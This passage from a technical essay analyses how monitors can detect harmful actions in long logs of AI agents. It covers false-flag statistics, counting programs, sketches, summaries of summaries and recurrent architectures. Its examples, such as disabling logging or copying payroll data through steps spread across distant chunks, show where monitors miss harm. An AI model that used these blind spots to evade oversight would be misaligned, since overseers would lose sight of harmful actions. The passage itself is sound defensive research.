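$$\sum_{k=33}^{2000} \binom{2000}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{2000-k} \approx 0.45\%.$$

The same kind of calculation shows that a monitor can miss only about 0.9% of bad logs even if its model overlooks a fifth of the bad actions.

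This works because 30 bad actions stand out against 20 false flags. With five bad actions, the expected total is 24, and the alarm would go off for fewer than 4% of such logs. The labels must be much more accurate when the rule has a low limit, as in the deletions question. A program can recognize most deletion commands without any model, leaving mainly those hidden inside scripts.

Programs can also track things other than totals. *Cadence* (2026) describes LivePlan, a tool that sorts a coding agent's actions into workflow phases and records them in a graph, so that simple rules can detect loops and skipped phases. The same method would work for the logging question, with "on" and "off" as the two states.

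### Errors that occur together

The low error rates depend heavily on the model's mistakes being independent. Suppose the false-flag rate still averages 1%, but it is 0.5% in nine logs out of ten and 5.5% in the tenth, because its project keeps running a harmless command that the model misjudges. The tenth log then gets about 110 false flags. Every such log sets off the alarm, so the false-alarm rate rises from 0.45% to 10%.

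It takes very little correlation to do this. If any two labels in a log have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total is

$$n p (1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho],$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $p$ the average false-flag rate. In the example $\rho$ is only 0.023, but the standard deviation rises from 4.4 to 30. Raising the threshold to 130 would silence most of the noisy logs, but it would also miss the bad logs with 44 flags.

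Misses can cluster too. The 30 bad actions in a log are probably similar, so the model may catch all 30 in 80% of logs and none in the rest. Its average detection rate would be unchanged, but the monitor would miss about 20% of the bad logs instead of 0.9%.

One model following one set of instructions is likely to repeat its mistakes, so operators should set the threshold using totals from real harmless logs, not the binomial formula. They could also count distinct files or commands instead of flags. Then 200 flags from cleaning the same build folder would count once.

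### Models that read by writing code

The best evidence for this repair comes from OOLONG, the benchmark of totals over long lists. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stored the text as a variable in a Python program instead of putting it in the model's input. The model writes code that examines parts of the text and can call a model on each part. At recursion depth 0, the code cannot call models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at depth 2, the called models can write code and make calls of their own.

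Wang repeated the experiment with two other models. These are the OOLONG scores:

| How the model reads | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 44.0 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| With code, depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.5 | not tested | not tested |
| With code, depth 1 | 56.0 | 48.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| With code, depth 2 | 56.5 | 26.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |
| With code, depth 3 | 58.0 | 32.0 | not tested | not tested |

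GPT-5 did better when its code could call a model than when it read the list directly, but it did worse with code alone. The calls let a model label each line while the code did the counting, whereas models without them had to classify entries by keywords. The 131,000-token lists fit within GPT-5's input limit, so the ability to handle longer inputs doesn't explain the gain.

Deeper recursion hurt three of the four models. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's drop to syntax errors, because each extra level of calls gives the model more code to get wrong. Wang also found that DeepSeek's accuracy on a simple search task fell from 100% when reading directly to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2. The average time per question rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. In one case the model ignored the text and listed the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics.

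The evidence against depth 2 is weak, though. Wang ran 20 questions once per setting, so Kimi's drop from 60 to 55 amounts to about one question. The two direct scores are also weak baselines, since DeepSeek's zero was a formatting failure and Kimi's 86.6 may come from very short lists.

The depth of delegation probably needs to match the task. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to delegate work to copies of itself. It scored 0.320 out of 1 on the game transcripts in OOLONG, compared with 0.203 for a model trained to work alone. Nearly all its successful runs delegated only one level deep, which is enough to split a text into chunks and add up the results. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a crafting game where items depend on other items. It learned to delegate more deeply on harder tasks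 and solved 88% of the hardest ones, compared with 20% for the same model trained to work alone.

Better accuracy took more time. On the transcripts, the delegating model took 14 times as long because it read the text, while the other model mostly searched for patterns.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* goes further and gives each part of the list to a complete agent with its own files and tools. On 199 OOLONG questions, GPT-5 scored 59.2 when reading directly, 64.4 as a recursive language model, 71.8 as an ordinary coding agent and 81.4 with this method. Some lists were too long for GPT-5 to read directly, so part of the improvement comes from being able to read the whole list. The three lower scores come from another paper.

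Totals remained difficult even then. Scores were 69 on questions with a numerical answer and between 87 and 89 on questions about labels, comparisons and users. OOLONG gives only partial credit for a total that is off by one, which explains some of the difference. A monitor that compares a total to a threshold could tolerate such an error unless the total is close to the threshold.

### Counting different names in two kilobytes

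Some rules depend on how many different things an agent touched, such as how many different customers' records it opened. A program can keep a list of names, but the list grows with each new name. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches a HyperLogLog sketch to the model, an established method for estimating the number of different items in a fixed amount of memory.

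The sketch has 2,048 small registers that start at zero. A hash function, which turns a name into a seemingly random but repeatable number, assigns each name a register and a rank. High ranks are rare, with each rank half as likely as the one below it. The register keeps the highest rank it has received:

$$M_j \leftarrow \max(M_j, r).$$

A repeated name produces the same register and rank, so it changes nothing. Many high values in the registers indicate many different names.

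Sketches of separate chunks can also be combined exactly, by taking the larger value in each register. Averages don't carry enough information for this. A chunk with the scores 0 and 2 and a chunk with the single score 1 both average 1, but adding a score of 0 to each changes the averages to 2/3 and 1/2. Storing sums and counts would solve that problem, but a name that appeared in two chunks would still be counted twice.

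In the experiments, the sketch took 2 kilobytes and its error on a million records averaged 1.6%. Merging sketches of up to 256 chunks gave exactly the same result as one pass. On 1,200 questions based on OOLONG lists, Gemma 4 scored 99.3% with the sketch's estimates and Qwen 3.6 scored 91.1%. Both scored 100% when they wrote and ran code instead, but Gemma then averaged 209 output tokens and Qwen 1,260, compared with about two with the sketch.

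Song and colleagues took the names and labels from the dataset, so the experiments don't test whether a model can extract them from raw text. A log of 2,000 actions rarely needs a sketch, because an exact list of 300 names takes only a few kilobytes. The sketch would be more useful for totals over thousands of logs. It can't answer the credential question, because it doesn't store names and a 2% error on 300 credentials is about six.

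### Reminders and repeated checks

Some repairs change how the monitor reads the transcript without changing the monitor itself. Martin and Roger inserted a reminder after each tool call to look for harmful actions. This helped the monitor catch obvious harm, but not subtler harm with 300,000 tokens of ordinary work on either side.

They also ran the monitor repeatedly on transcripts cut off at different points. More frequent checks caught more harm, because the harmful action was more often near the end of the text, where models detect it best. *Cadence* also describes Wink, which guides coding agents and similarly has a language model inspect their work at fixed intervals.

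Repeated checks use many more tokens if each one rereads the log from the beginning. At 400 tokens per action, reading the overnight log once takes 800,000 tokens. Checking after every 100 actions takes 8.4 million, and checking after every action takes about 800 million. More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. Twenty independent checks with a false-alarm rate of 1% each would flag 18% of harmless logs, although real checks overlap and would make many of the same mistakes.

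Neither method adds up anything, so for the deletions question the monitor would still need the earlier count.

### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic's *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes another way to combine evidence, which the company uses to monitor customers' use of a model that can operate a computer. A model first summarizes each interaction, which may have hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report includes a harm rating and cites particular interactions so that human reviewers can check them.

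The system was meant to detect harm that no single interaction reveals. For example, a request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, even though its instructions hadn't specifically mentioned them.

Staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on overall patterns highly reliable, but do not report how many harmful patterns the system missed.

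Even 98% may not be enough when the evidence is spread out. If we divide the overnight log into 20 chunks and each summary has a 2% chance of omitting something important, about a third of logs will have at least one such omission. A detail can also seem unimportant within its chunk. "The agent archived a temporary folder" is a fair summary of action 800 in the payroll example, but without the folder's name, nobody can connect it to the payroll file.

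Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, prove how long a summary must be if the question comes only afterwards. They treat the summary as a single message from someone who has the text to someone who has the question. To answer whether any given name was among $N$ recorded names, out of $U$ possible ones, without error, the message needs at least about

$$N \log_2 (U/N)$$

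bits. For 300 credentials with 40-bit identifiers, that is about 9,500 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so even a perfect summary would need more than 550 tokens for the credentials alone.

Real summaries do much worse than the theory allows. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's summarizing service a set of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about which items were in the set. Answers based on the summary were wrong almost as often as random guesses.

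A monitor's operator usually knows the rules before the log begins, so each summary can include fixed fields for the facts those rules depend on, such as whether logging is on, the number of deletions and the names of open credentials. A program can then carry these fields exactly from one chunk to the next.

### What splitting loses

Separate readers can't notice a connection between their chunks. If each chunk has 100 actions, the copy of the payroll file is in the first chunk, the archive command is in the eighth and the upload is in the nineteenth. Each action looks harmless to its reader. Overlapping the chunks slightly wouldn't help, because the actions are hundreds of lines apart.

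The monitor could read chunks in combination instead. Twenty chunks form 190 pairs, which would take about 15 million tokens to read. But the payroll chain spans three chunks, and reading all 1,140 groups of three would take about 137 million.

Zhang and colleagues tested a task of this kind by asking for all pairs of list entries that meet a condition. On a list of only 32,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly, 58 with code at depth 1, and 76 with code at depth 3. Once a model has labelled the entries, code can compare every pair of labels with little compute. But the question specified which connection to look for. A monitor told only to look for anything suspicious may fail to extract the relevant details.

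A model could write down the source and destination of every file copy, and a program could follow the links in order. The result depends on every link. If the model records each copy correctly 95% of the time, it gets every link right in 86% of three-copy chains and 60% of ten-copy chains.

### A state that can flip

A different architecture might keep track of such facts without outside help. A recurrent network, which updates a state of fixed size at every token, needs only one number $s$ for the logging question. The number starts at 1 for "on", each switch command changes it to $-s$, and every other token leaves it unchanged, so the network doesn't have to count the commands. After 40 switch commands $s$ is 1, and after 41 it is −1.

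Many fast recurrent designs can't do this, because they can shrink their state but not reverse it, like the probe with a memory described earlier. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use a layer that can. It stores its state as a grid of numbers $S$ and updates it by

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\,(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + v_t k_t^{\top},$$

where $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are vectors computed from the current token, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1. Let $k_t = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, with $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ so close to 1 that we can treat them as 1. The expression in brackets then becomes

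$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which swaps two entries. If (1, 0) means "on", a switch command turns it into (0, 1), and the next one turns it back. Without the factor 2, the state becomes (0.5, 0.5) after one command, and the information is gone.

The same operation can track which file has which name as an agent repeatedly swaps the names of five files. A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot do this once the log is long enough. In small trained networks, the recurrent design stayed nearly perfect on a similar task at every length tested, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the length grew.

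*Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026) adds a small recurrent network alongside a transformer and feeds its state into the transformer's layers. Mohri proves that the combination can recognize every regular language, including parity, and reports that it generalizes to longer inputs on tasks where ordinary transformers fail.

### Hybrids and the limit of a fixed state

A recurrent state can't hold everything, however well the network updates it. For example, 200 bits can't record which of 300 credentials are still active. In a test by Merrill and colleagues, a small recurrent network had to look up one entry in a list of 128 bits. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

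Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers, which can look back at the original text. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone, assuming TC0 is smaller than NC1. One example is following a series of swaps and then looking up the item the result points to. A monitor would face this problem if an agent swapped several file names and uploaded one of the files, and the monitor had to work out what that file contained. The small hybrid network was nearly perfect on the task at every length tested. Without the factor 2, its accuracy fell to 57% with 128 swaps.

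Some widely used hybrids, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, don't include the factor. Their attention layers might still compute parity the way a transformer can, but their recurrent layers lack the simple method that the factor provides.

At full size, memory is less of a constraint. Each recurrent layer in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid stores about one megabyte, far more than 300 credential names need. A standard attention layer in a comparable transformer stores 512 megabytes at 32,000 tokens, and more as the text gets longer. But a trained model may not use its recurrent memory well. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) reset either the recurrent state or the attention memory after a model had read a text, and found that the recurrent state doesn't work as a memory for looking things up.

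Hybrids still depend on attention to find particular facts. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) cites evidence that one attention layer for every three to six recurrent layers restores the recall of a full transformer. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) describes some newer designs in which the recurrent layers can also look up a few of the best-matching entries in the attention memory. Both approaches must still pick the relevant entry from many similar ones, so diluted or inaccurate attention scores remain a problem.

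On RULER, a benchmark made up mostly of search tasks, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and the comparable transformer scored 70.9. Some of that difference comes from a better method for extending the input length, and the hybrid scored 76.9 when both models used the same method. These results are encouraging for long inputs, but they don't involve totals or harmful actions.

### A repair for each question

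For the overnight log, these repairs fit the six questions best:

| Question | Repair | What to carry between chunks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Read short chunks, then review whatever they flag | Nothing | Many chances of a false alarm |
| Logging | Program with two states, or a recurrent layer that can flip | On or off | One wrong label reverses the answer |
| Deletions | Program that counts | The count so far | Deletions hidden in scripts |
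| Majority | Program that adds 1 or subtracts 1 | The current lead | Close votes and errors that occur together |
| Credential | Program that keeps a list of open credentials | The list | Names missing from the transcript |
| Copying | Model that records each copy, program that follows the links | Files that may contain private data | One missed copy breaks the chain |

The password question gains least from separate labels, because one wrong flag is enough for a false alarm. To keep false alarms to 1% of harmless logs, the model could wrongly flag only about one action in 200,000. A second review of the flagged actions would allow a higher rate. If the model wrongly flags 1% of actions, a review that clears 99% of those flags still leaves false alarms in 18% of harmless logs, while one that clears 99.9% leaves them in only 2%.
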